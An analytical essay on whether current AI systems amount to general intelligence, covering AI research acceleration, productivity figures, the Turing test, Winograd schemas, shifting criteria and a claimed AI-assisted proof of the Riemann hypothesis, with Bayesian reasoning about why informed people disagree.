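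METR, with unusual access to Anthropic, investigated the more important question of whether all this code has led to faster research. According to a summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

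Outsiders can't properly check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the estimate is roughly right, it supports the idea that LLMs could help researchers find a successor, provided that Claude can contribute new ideas as well as build more of what already exists. The 45-fold increase in code came with only about twice the progress.

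### Where does the extra work go?

Two studies from 2026 found something similar elsewhere. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output using AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) per developer did double. The share that the firm later reversed didn't rise, so the extra changes weren't obviously worse. But a pull request is only a step toward a product, and people ordered to double a number will often do so whether or not they get more useful work done.

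The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose coding takes a share *c* of the work needed for a release, and AI makes it *s* times as fast while everything else stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of

1/((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*).

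A 180% increase in coding means *s* is 2.8. If coding was 36% of the work, releases would rise by 30%, which is what the economists found. Even if coding became instant, releases would rise by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it, test it and persuade somebody to use it. The fall from 180% to 30% therefore doesn't show that the new code is bad. It also doesn't show whether AI is unable to do the other 64% of the work or whether nobody has asked it to.

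AI's effect is even harder to see in the figures for a whole economy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, more than twice the long-run average. But quarterly figures fluctuate and can rise for many reasons. Suppose AI made a tenth of the economy 15% more productive over three years. Overall productivity would rise by an extra half a percentage point a year, which would matter a great deal over a decade but would be easy to miss in one quarter.

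### Missing ability or slow adoption?

Hong and colleagues call the contrast between benchmark scores and economic impact a "productivity paradox". They think 65% isn't good enough, since a person still has to find and fix every mistake. The alternative explanation is that AI is already good enough for much more than people use it for, but businesses are slow to change.

Electricity is the standard precedent for a long delay between a technology's arrival and its economic effect. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners who switched often replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor, which drove the same shafts and belts and saved little. The large gains came in the 1920s, after factories had put a small motor in each machine and arranged the machines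 to suit the work. As the economic historian Paul David argued in 1990, anyone who judged the motor by its effect on output in 1900 would have badly underrated it.

Something like this is clearly happening with AI. If a firm produces twice as many pull requests with the same number of reviewers, the reviewers become the bottleneck, and the firm has to reorganize before it sees much benefit. But slow adoption can't explain the results of the Remote Labor Index or Epoch AI's test. In both, the model got the task, the files and the tools, and no cautious manager or regulator stood in the way. It still usually produced work that a client or employer would reject. And once a model could make an acceptable chart, Epoch AI started using it for that almost immediately. So at least a large part of the gap must come from a lack of ability.

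Another problem with the comparison is that a motor can't adapt, so factories had to adapt to it. A capable new employee does most of the adapting, by learning who to ask, which rules people actually follow and what the boss means by "soon". A machine with general intelligence should be able to do much of this too. So if companies have to reorganize before AI is useful, that is some evidence that AI lacks the kind of learning for which it scored zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

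This argument has limits, because low output is weak evidence of low ability wherever the law or a lack of trust prevents AI from trying. A surgeon who moves to a country that doesn't recognize foreign licences can't practise there, but is no less intelligent than before. Companies may also have good reasons to deny a capable system access to their bank accounts.

### What about spreadsheets?

Judging a system by its economic value can also overstate its intelligence. VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program, went on sale in 1979. It could redo accounts in seconds that might take a bookkeeper all day. Spreadsheets have since been worth a great deal to businesses, but few people consider them a step toward general intelligence.

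Farming is a harder case for the charter's definition. In 1900, about four in ten American workers worked in agriculture. Machines now do most of that work, and do it better. The same is true of much of the weaving, digging, carrying and calculating that people then did for a living. By the standards of 1900, machines may already outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It doesn't seem that way because the price of a job tends to collapse once a machine can do it, and people move on to work that machines can't do.

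A defender of the charter can reply that a tractor isn't "highly autonomous" and that a spreadsheet needs a person to decide what goes in the cells. This is a good answer to both examples, but it doesn't address Chollet's point that enough practice can produce skill without the ability to learn. A company could train a separate system for every existing occupation. Together, the systems might meet the charter's definition when they went on sale, but they would gradually stop meeting it as new kinds of work appeared.

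Doing badly at paid work doesn't show a lack of general intelligence either. A bright ten-year-old has general intelligence but would earn close to zero on the Remote Labor Index. In fifteen years that child will have learned to do some of those projects, and a record of paid work captures this capacity to learn least well.

Revenue from AI is poor evidence of progress toward general intelligence because it could come from one very useful narrow skill. The range of work AI can do is better evidence. A model that goes from failing nearly everything to producing acceptable work on 38 of 240 assorted freelance projects is no longer comparable to a narrow tool like a spreadsheet, even though it failed the other 202.

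## Have the criteria been changed after AI met them?

Many AI researchers complain that people stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a tendency known as the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes and AI researchers are left with only the problems they haven't solved.

The best-known version of this complaint comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted him in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said he had been misquoted, and that his remark was that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. The misquotation describes a fairly harmless habit of naming, such as no longer calling the machine that reads addresses at the post office AI. The original is a more serious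 charge, because if people stop accepting each sign of intelligence as soon as a machine shows it, no machine could ever count as progress.

Some criteria should be dropped, though. If a school finds that pupils can pass an exam by memorizing last year's answers, it should write a different exam. Comparing what people said about a criterion before and after a machine met it helps show whether they have learned something about the criterion or are just avoiding an unwelcome result.

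### Chess

In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, pointed out that people generally believed good chess required thinking, so if a machine played well, they would have to either admit that machines could think or narrow their idea of thinking.

In his 1979 book, Hofstadter guessed that any programs that could beat anyone at chess would not be "exclusively chess programs". They would be programs of general intelligence, and might answer an invitation to play with "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Davis, who quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalls that this seemed far-fetched even at the time.

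In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Garry Kasparov. The Spokesman-Review quotes Hofstadter's reaction: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Hofstadter added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could bypass deep thinking, much as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings. Chabris recounts in *Brave New Chess World* that Kasparov came back to win that match but lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5.

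Hofstadter's 1979 passage made two separate claims. One was that a general intelligence would have certain traits, including moods and the ability to talk about poetry. The other was that only a general intelligence could beat everyone at chess. Deep Blue refuted the second claim, because it could beat everyone at chess but obviously didn't have those traits. Hofstadter seems to have narrowed the idea of thinking, as Shannon predicted, but he kept his description of general intelligence and gave up only a mistaken belief about chess.

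Like the sceptics, IBM denied that Deep Blue was intelligent, according to *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, and Bill Gates said something similar. Kasparov had the most pride at stake but was more generous, describing a pawn sacrifice from the first game as "a wonderful and extremely human move" in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*.

In 1996, the AI researcher Drew McDermott told students that computers would need many years to challenge the best players. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted the mistake and remarked on how many people were now rushing to say that Deep Blue wasn't intelligent. Like Hofstadter, McDermott compared chess to flight, but drew the opposite conclusion. McDermott argued that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. The comparison can't settle the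 matter, because the two disagree about whether "thinking" names a result, as "flying" does, or a particular way to get it.

Hofstadter later made a different complaint, that Deep Blue revealed nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes his 2013 remark, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", similarly complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. These are reasonable objections to how researchers spent their time, but a machine can have some intelligence without explaining how human intelligence works.

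### Conversation

In Alan Turing's original test, the interrogator questions a person and a machine together, instead of a single hidden partner. In his 1950 paper proposing it, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling which was which after five minutes. He also expected the meaning of words to have changed enough by then that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

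Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Interrogators had five minutes to talk to both partners on a split screen. Some of the LLMs had instructions to act like an introverted 19-year-old who used slang and didn't know very much. Over 1,023 games, interrogators picked the machine as the human at these rates:

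| System | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% |

Turing's prediction amounts to a rate of at least 30%, which GPT-4.5 reached even without the persona. But ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly follows simple rules for turning a person's statements back into questions, reached 23%, and 27% among the people recruited online. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they thought no AI would be so rude. The 30% criterion is not very demanding if such a simple program nearly meets it.

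A perfect imitation of a person would score 50%, because interrogators could only guess. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, so it fitted their idea of a human better than the actual humans did. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the most reliable reasons for identifying someone as human was that the person didn't know something. Turing partly foresaw this, suggesting that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems rather than directly measuring intelligence.

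Turing died in 1954, so nobody knows what he would have made of the result. Critics didn't need a new objection. Jones and Bergen note that by 1964 philosophers were already arguing that people are too easily fooled for the test to mean much. Other critics thought it was too hard, because the machine has to deceive while the person only has to be honest. Turing wanted questions about "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", but a typical game in this experiment had eight messages. One can accept that GPT-4.5 passed the test as most people understand it and still doubt that five minutes of chat tests much of general intelligence.

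### Trophies and suitcases

Hector Levesque, an AI researcher, proposed a replacement for Turing's test that would leave less room for evasive chat. The test-taker reads a sentence like "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and must say what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so a program that always picks the nearer noun, or the first one, will get only half the answers right. Levesque named these pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair in 1972.

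At its boldest, *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) claimed that anything that answered a series of its questions correctly would very probably be "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". Levesque and his colleagues preferred the weaker claim that it would be behaving in a way we would say shows thinking in people. They also called it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the key words could give the right answer to Winograd's own example.

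They did allow that they might be wrong about the method. If statistics drawn from large collections of text worked better than hand-written knowledge, they wrote, "so be it." But about a page later they said that a system using only statistics, without knowledge of the world or anything like reasoning, would violate the spirit of the test. They could therefore cite the paper either to accept an LLM's success or to reject it.

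The contest's web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, gives 58% as the best score, which was too low for a prize. Then in May 2019 a language model reached 72.5% on a standard set of Winograd schema questions, and another passed 90% that November.

Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, two of the three people who had made the 2012 claim, later co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). They and their colleagues say that the questions were easy for people and easy to mark, but were not an adequate test of common sense. In their view, the models' success is "not even guaranteed to be progress" toward common sense. They now think they were wrong to assume that because people use common sense to work out what "it" means, a machine must too.

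Others had reached this conclusion before the models succeeded, so it doesn't look like a convenient discovery. Vid Kocijan and colleagues print an email that Hofstadter sent Davis in February 2011, eight years before that success. Hofstadter predicted that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the puzzles without any understanding. Ed Hovy said the same year that a smart graduate student could probably crack the problem, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance. In 2013 Charles Ortiz suggested making systems explain their answers, but the organizers decided against this because they couldn't see how to mark the explanations.

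It was honest of Davis and Morgenstern to admit the mistake. But their new position has a problem, because LLMs now readily explain their answers, and nobody has settled how good an explanation would have to be. A test in a different format is more helpful. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the same facts about what fits inside what apply to a trophy in a suitcase and milk in a bottle. Humanity's Sixth Sense tests some of this knowledge with pictures, and AI still does much worse than people on it. A system with a general grasp of size and space ought to do better, though some of the errors may come from poor vision rather than poor common sense.

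### Famous open problems

A week after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accused sceptics of playing a "neverending shell game". The imagined sceptic in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) says that of course AI can solve famous problems, nobody ever denied it, and the time to worry will be when AI does the next thing. When AI does that too, the sceptic repeats the speech with a new demand.

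Aaronson recalls that twenty years earlier, even the most sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved the Clay Millennium Problems. These are seven mathematical problems, including Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, with a prize of a million dollars each. Aaronson says he used to talk this way himself and now accepts the consequence.

The charge is harder to prove against any particular sceptic, because a group can seem to change its criteria when no individual has. If one sceptic asks for a solution to a Millennium Problem and another asks for a car that can drive anywhere, a proof satisfies only the first. When LeCun replied to the Riemann proof by pointing out that AI still can't drive, he was repeating one of his oldest complaints. Marcus's comparison of the proof to Deep Blue is also consistent with what he has long argued. The charge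 would better fit someone who said that LLMs could never produce original proofs and who now says that proofs don't matter.

Aaronson tests for hindsight by asking whether, if he had received the recent news twenty years ago, he would have agreed that it looked like the beginning of a singularity, a runaway acceleration of AI. He is sure that he would have. This is a good way to stop people pretending that they expected everything, but a surprise shows only that some belief was wrong, not which one. If Hofstadter had received the news about the chess computer Deep Blue in 1979, the prediction in his book would have led him to conclude, wrongly, that somebody had built a general intelligence.

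The criterion Aaronson remembers was also a criterion for when to be alarmed about AI. Someone could agree with Aaronson that AI will transform everyone's life and still deny that any existing system is general.

### The proxy defence

Sceptics usually answer, as Kocijan and colleagues do, that the criterion was only a proxy for something harder to test, and that machines met it in a way its designers hadn't foreseen. The strength of this answer depends on how likely it was that a system without general intelligence would pass.

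Suppose that before a test, someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a system has general intelligence. They expect a general system to pass 90% of the time and any other system to pass only once in a thousand attempts. If the system passes, the probability that it is general should rise to

(0.01 × 0.9)/(0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 90%.

If other systems would in fact pass 30% of the time, the same calculation gives about 3%. Passing the test is then almost worthless as evidence, whereas in the first case it was nearly conclusive. The pass alone doesn't show which case applies.

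Other evidence can show whether a machine passed a test without general intelligence. Deep Blue certainly did, because it could only play chess. For Winograd schemas, researchers could check whether the models that passed also handled common sense in other forms. A sceptic who decides after each success, without such evidence, that the test must have been easy has a view that no test result could change.

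A series of surprises should still make sceptics less confident. If experts have repeatedly been wrong about which tasks require general intelligence, they are probably not very good at judging this, and a sceptic who is certain that current methods will fail at the next task is relying on the same kind of judgment.

### Does news about AI change what people value?

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, both at Stanford, suspected that people change their criteria because AI threatens their sense of being special. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they tested this. They listed ten human attributes that people share with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten that are distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public saw the two groups this way.

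In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read an article about the AI revolution and half read one about trees. They then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. Santoro and Monin ran five studies with 5,111 participants in total, and in one of them just mentioning that AI was advancing had a similar effect. They ran the experiments before ChatGPT made LLMs famous, according to their summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists.

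They had also expected people to give less importance to logic, language and the other shared attributes, but this didn't happen. People just gave more importance to what machines lacked. Their result therefore differs from the one McCorduck described, even though both are called the AI effect.

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports three later experiments, with 920 participants in total, that did find a downgrade. In the first, one group read that robots had become remarkably capable of thinking and acting, a second read that robots were still very limited, and a third read nothing. All 240 participants then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 to 7.

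| What people read | Average rating | Difference from the "capable" group |
|---|---|---|
| Robots are very capable | 4.65 | – |
| Nothing | 5.01 | 0.46 standard deviations |
| Robots are very limited | 5.20 | 0.59 standard deviations |

By the usual conventions, these effects are medium-sized. In a second experiment, with 350 people, those who read about capable robots also gave lower ratings. They felt more strongly, by 0.84 standard deviations, that the line between humans and machines was blurring.

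However, the lower ratings are hard to interpret because of how the question was worded. A 1 meant that an ability was more essential for robots, and a 7 that it was more essential for humans. People who have just read that robots can plan may choose a lower number because they now consider planning essential to robots, without thinking that it matters less to humans. Santoro and Monin asked only about humans, so their finding that the shared attributes held their value is probably more reliable on this point.

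Standards for judging work seem to shift too. A preprint, *Moving the Goal Posts*, finds that after ChatGPT's release, people in Reddit's art forums and critics on the website Artnet put more weight on criteria that don't apply to AI. In an experiment, people who first judged an AI-made sculpture also gave such criteria more weight when they then rated a human-made one.

These studies make it plausible that some people revise their criteria to comfort themselves, but none of them surveyed experts about what counts as general intelligence. A comforting revision can also be correct. Hofstadter may well have been relieved to decide that chess didn't require thought, but he was right that Deep Blue played chess well without general intelligence.

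### How to tell revision from evasion

Motives are hard to observe, so looking at the revision itself is more useful. A revision is more credible if somebody named the flaw in the old criterion before a machine met it, because then nobody can have invented the flaw to explain the result away. The new criterion should also apply to people, so that machines aren't held to a higher standard than the humans who set it. Whoever proposes the revision should also state what would count next, or the argument can go on forever.

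Chess does fairly well on the first point. Hofstadter didn't see the flaw in time, but Davis remembers thinking the prediction far-fetched in 1979, and chess programs of the 1970s were already getting stronger by searching through more moves. People also meet the new criterion, since nearly all of them can do many things besides play one game. The old passage about poetry already gave a rough answer to what would count next. LLMs can discuss poetry at length, even if they don't get bored with chess. In a 2023 interview, Hofstadter said that the progress of AI was making some of his core beliefs collapse, which suggests that he had changed the criterion for good reasons and accepted the consequences.

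The ARC tests are a harder case, because ARC Prize replaces each one after AI systems master it and already plans a fourth. François Chollet's 2019 paper introducing the original puzzles did list several weaknesses, including that nobody had established whether success on them predicted success at anything else. In December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well on those puzzles, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. He stated this rule too late to justify discounting o3, but before AI systems mastered the second and third tests, so replacing those two is what Chollet had said ARC Prize would do.

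ARC Prize checked that members of the public could solve the tests so far, although many attempts at the games failed. This may be harder to show for the planned ARC-AGI-4, which is meant to test invention, because many intelligent people go years without inventing anything. If ordinary testers can't do the tasks, a machine's failure will be weak evidence that it falls short of human general intelligence.

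The succession is weakest on what would count next. ARC Prize publishes exact scoring rules for each test, so everyone knows what passing means, but no particular score would count as reaching AGI. Chollet's rule doesn't supply one, because nobody can prove that a task easy for people and hard for AI is impossible to create. At best, people can report that they have tried and failed. ARC Prize could largely answer the charge of evasion by saying, before it releases ARC-AGI-4, what it will conclude if a machine does well. (Some sceptics have gone further and staked money on written terms.)

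### When companies change the definition

People who build AI also change the criteria, and they often have a commercial reason to. In December 2024 OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and matter much less. He seems to have had a lower standard in mind than the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires machines to outperform people at most paid work, because it is hard to see how such machines could matter so little.

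OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used a different standard. According to leaked documents described in Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing*, the companies defined AGI as an AI system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. They had a practical reason to choose a number, since Microsoft stood to lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, and courts and accountants can measure profit more easily than intelligence.

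Profit is a very poor criterion for general intelligence, though. Like revenue, it can come from one narrow skill. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. And a machine that could do everything a person can might never earn that much if competition kept prices low. Profit therefore measures something different from the charter's standard and isn't simply a lower one.

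In October 2025 the companies announced a revised agreement. OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. This is an improvement in one respect, since OpenAI could no longer decide alone. But the announcement replaced a bad criterion with a verification procedure, without saying what standard the experts should apply.

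Meanwhile, several executives were losing interest in the term AGI. Gizmodo reports that Altman called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called it "outdated". Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, doubted that AGI as defined in the OpenAI contract would arrive any time soon and dismissed self-declared AGI as "benchmark hacking". Gizmodo argues that LLMs can't reach AGI and that the companies are avoiding the term because they don't want to be reminded of their promise to build it. Some in the industry say instead that they now have more ambitious goals.

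Either explanation could be true of some companies, and the change of vocabulary isn't enough to tell which. AGI is a vague term, as people on every side have complained for years, so there are good reasons to stop using it. But OpenAI did not stop for long. Only about a year after Altman called the term not very useful, Greg Brockman claimed that AGI had arrived.

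## Why does the same evidence divide informed people?

People who have never changed their criteria can still draw opposite conclusions from the same result. For example, people disagree about what the proof of the Riemann hypothesis means for AI, though few of them doubt that the theorem is true.

The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. The inputs where it equals zero, called its zeros, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1, and Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that it is always exactly ½. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions an earlier AI proof that the real part is always within 3/8 of ½.

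### What Alpöge and Claude each did

Claude had tried the problem before. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked to work on the hypothesis, had failed to settle it but had found a new related result. Levent Alpöge was one of two Anthropic mathematicians who examined that work.

The later, successful attempt adapted an old idea. A version of the hypothesis holds for function fields, a simpler setting in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. In his proof for this setting, Sergei Stepanov constructs a function that equals zero many times over at each of the points being counted. The function can have only a limited number of zeros, which limits the number of points. This method is hard to extend to whole numbers because it would require something like differentiating them.

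Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of how they got around this. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a toy version of the problem, and guided Claude to the real setting that matched it. This led them to try replacing the repeated zeros with chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using √*X* lifts for a sum of length *X*, so a sum of length one million would need a chain of a thousand. Alpöge thought this one suggestion would astonish other mathematicians, and said there were tens of others like it.

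Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude seems to have supplied many of the crucial ideas. This is the account of one participant, who works for the company that sells Claude but also has the most to gain from claiming the ideas for himself.

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, with no paper for people to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

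### Four readings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, found the proof alarming. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, he says that for three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the warning sign for dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compares the news to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That isn't weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is.

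According to Lichtenberg, Alexandr Wang of Meta thinks that a lack of intelligence no longer holds AI back, and that AI still needs specialist knowledge, "plumbing" and experiments.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it brought AGI. He argued that Claude needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and that the work relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people or more built over several years. Biology and business have nothing similar, and answers there are much harder to verify, so Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess.

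Imperatrice reports Yann LeCun's quip about an AI that still can't drive. In it, LeCun denies that proofs are the right thing to look at, but he does not dispute the proof itself.

Marcus and Yudkowsky both think the methods work where a machine can test its answers, but they disagree about how much of the world allows such tests. The most important case is AI research. Anyone can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, but it is much harder to judge whether a research direction is worth a year's work. Wang and Marcus also describe a similar shortfall in different terms. Wang thinks AI has the intelligence and only lacks know-how in particular fields. But a general intelligence ought to be able to learn that know-how itself, as a new employee does, so Marcus could count the same gap as missing intelligence.

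Marcus's argument that nobody would have needed Alpöge if AGI had arrived is weaker than it looks. Mathematicians have general intelligence, and they had failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis for 167 years, so needing help with it can't show that a system lacks general intelligence. The guidance does make the proof weaker evidence of what Claude could do alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Guidance is therefore not always necessary, though none of those results was as famous as this one.

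The problem with the Deep Blue comparison is that Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude, which used the method behind the proof, also writes software and summarizes contracts. Marcus may still be right that the method won't carry over to other fields.

### How one proof can support two conclusions

Bayes' rule shows how two reasonable people can start with the same belief, see the same proof and end up far apart. Let *H* be the claim that current methods lead to general intelligence, and *E* the arrival of a proof like this one. The rule is

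*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*H*)*P*(*E* | *H*) / [*P*(*H*)*P*(*E* | *H*) + *P*(not *H*)*P*(*E* | not *H*)].

Suppose Ann and Ben both give *H* a probability of 30% and think such a proof is 60% likely if *H* is true. Ann thinks it is only 10% likely if *H* is false, because she believes great mathematics requires general intelligence. Ben puts that figure at 50%, because he thinks a system can do very advanced mathematics without being general.

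Ann: (0.3 × 0.6)/(0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18/0.25 = 72%

Ben: (0.3 × 0.6)/(0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.18/0.53 ≈ 34%

Ann has changed her mind and Ben has barely changed his, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning. They disagree only about how likely the proof would be if current methods were a dead end. They can't use the proof to settle that question, and people can easily argue about general intelligence for hours without noticing that this is what they disagree about.

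The example also shows why surprise alone doesn't settle the disagreement, since almost everybody was surprised. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. According to Mowshowitz, Claude gave a proof a 0.05% chance when someone asked about a 40-day window. So 60% and 50% are far too high to describe what people expected. But only the ratio between the two likelihoods affects the result, so the proof can move Ben far only if it is much more surprising on one hypothesis than on the other. If he had said 6% and 5% instead, he would have been astonished by the proof and would still have ended up at 34%.

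Tao also gave a reason for siding with Ann. In March, Williams reports, he said that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they are fairly sure it requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If they are right, a system that could only recombine familiar techniques should have failed. Marcus replies that nobody has yet reported any new techniques or concepts in the proof, whereas Alpöge says that one of the ideas was "new and shocking". Mathematicians haven't had time to work out who is right. Marcus gave the proof's length as 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called that figure a joke and that the true length is about 60,000.

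### Did the sceptics say so beforehand?

Ben's position is reasonable only if he held it before the proof appeared. Somebody who would have put the likelihood at 10% in October and puts it at 50% in December has adjusted the number to protect a conclusion. This is usually impossible to check because few people write down their likelihoods. Marcus, however, says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help more with mathematics than with other domains.

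His writing from that time largely supports him. The day after OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024, Marcus noted in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect* that nearly everything in the demonstration was mathematics, coding or puzzles. A company can create huge numbers of practice examples for problems like those in advance. He saw no evidence that o3 would work reliably on open-ended problems, and bet that it would be reliable for only some kinds of problem at best.

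Marcus returned to the question in October 2026, six weeks before the Riemann proof. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that the system behind OpenAI's mathematical results might be a legitimate step toward AGI, or just a clever use of Lean and invented practice problems "with no generality whatsoever". He complained that OpenAI had revealed too little for anyone to tell which.

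So Marcus didn't invent the distinction between checkable and open-ended problems to explain the proof away. However, he had predicted only that AI would improve more at mathematics than at other things, not how much it would improve. That prediction would also have come true if AI had become very good at olympiad problems and stopped there. Nothing in either piece implies that a dead-end method had a good chance of proving the most famous open problem in mathematics, which is roughly what Ben has to believe. Marcus deserves a good deal of credit for the prediction, but it doesn't justify his treating the proof as no evidence.

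Yudkowsky's claim about the warning sign needs the same check. It has some support from Scott Aaronson, who recalls that computer scientists used to say the time to panic would be when AI solved the Millennium Problems. Williams mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI system told to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware. But Bostrom uses the hypothesis as an example of a harmless-sounding goal, and doesn't say that whatever proves it must be superintelligent. If anything, the real proof was far easier to get than his story suggests.

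### The same claim under five kinds of definition

Ann and Ben share a hypothesis, but many people who argue about general intelligence don't, because their definitions measure different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* groups definitions of AGI by "unit of achievement" and applies them to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Its verdicts are based on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

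| What the definition counts | Does the claim pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | It can | The chosen tasks have to be broad enough |
| Replacing paid workers | Undecided | The claim includes no evidence of broad replacement |
| Level on a scale of ability and breadth | No | Google DeepMind rated such systems "Emerging", below "Competent" |
| Profile across human mental abilities | No | Severe weaknesses, especially in storing memories |
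| Efficiency at learning new skills | No | The best 2025 contest entry solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2 |

A sixth position declines to set any threshold, so the claim can neither pass nor fail.

The first and fourth kinds of definition both compare AI with a "well-educated adult", but the first requires a system to beat that person at a selection of tasks, while the fourth requires it to match them in every area. Someone who hears that AI outperforms an educated adult may think it has met the fourth definition when the speaker has evidence only for the first.

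The framework, called DAF-AGI, also includes an audit of who wrote each definition, who benefits from it and who can revise it. OpenAI, for example, wrote the definition in its charter and decides internally how to change it. That is a reason not to let the company decide alone when the definition has been met, though it doesn't make the definition wrong.

One person chose, sorted and scored the definitions, and the claim is a composite that nobody made in those words. The sorting also makes some disagreement inevitable, since definitions that count different things tend to give different answers. The split remains when the definitions are regrouped into those based on output and those based on underlying capacity, but by the paper's own account this isn't an independent test. One of the verdicts is already in doubt because GPT-6 Astra has since scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2. New evidence can still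 change the answer under a fixed definition.

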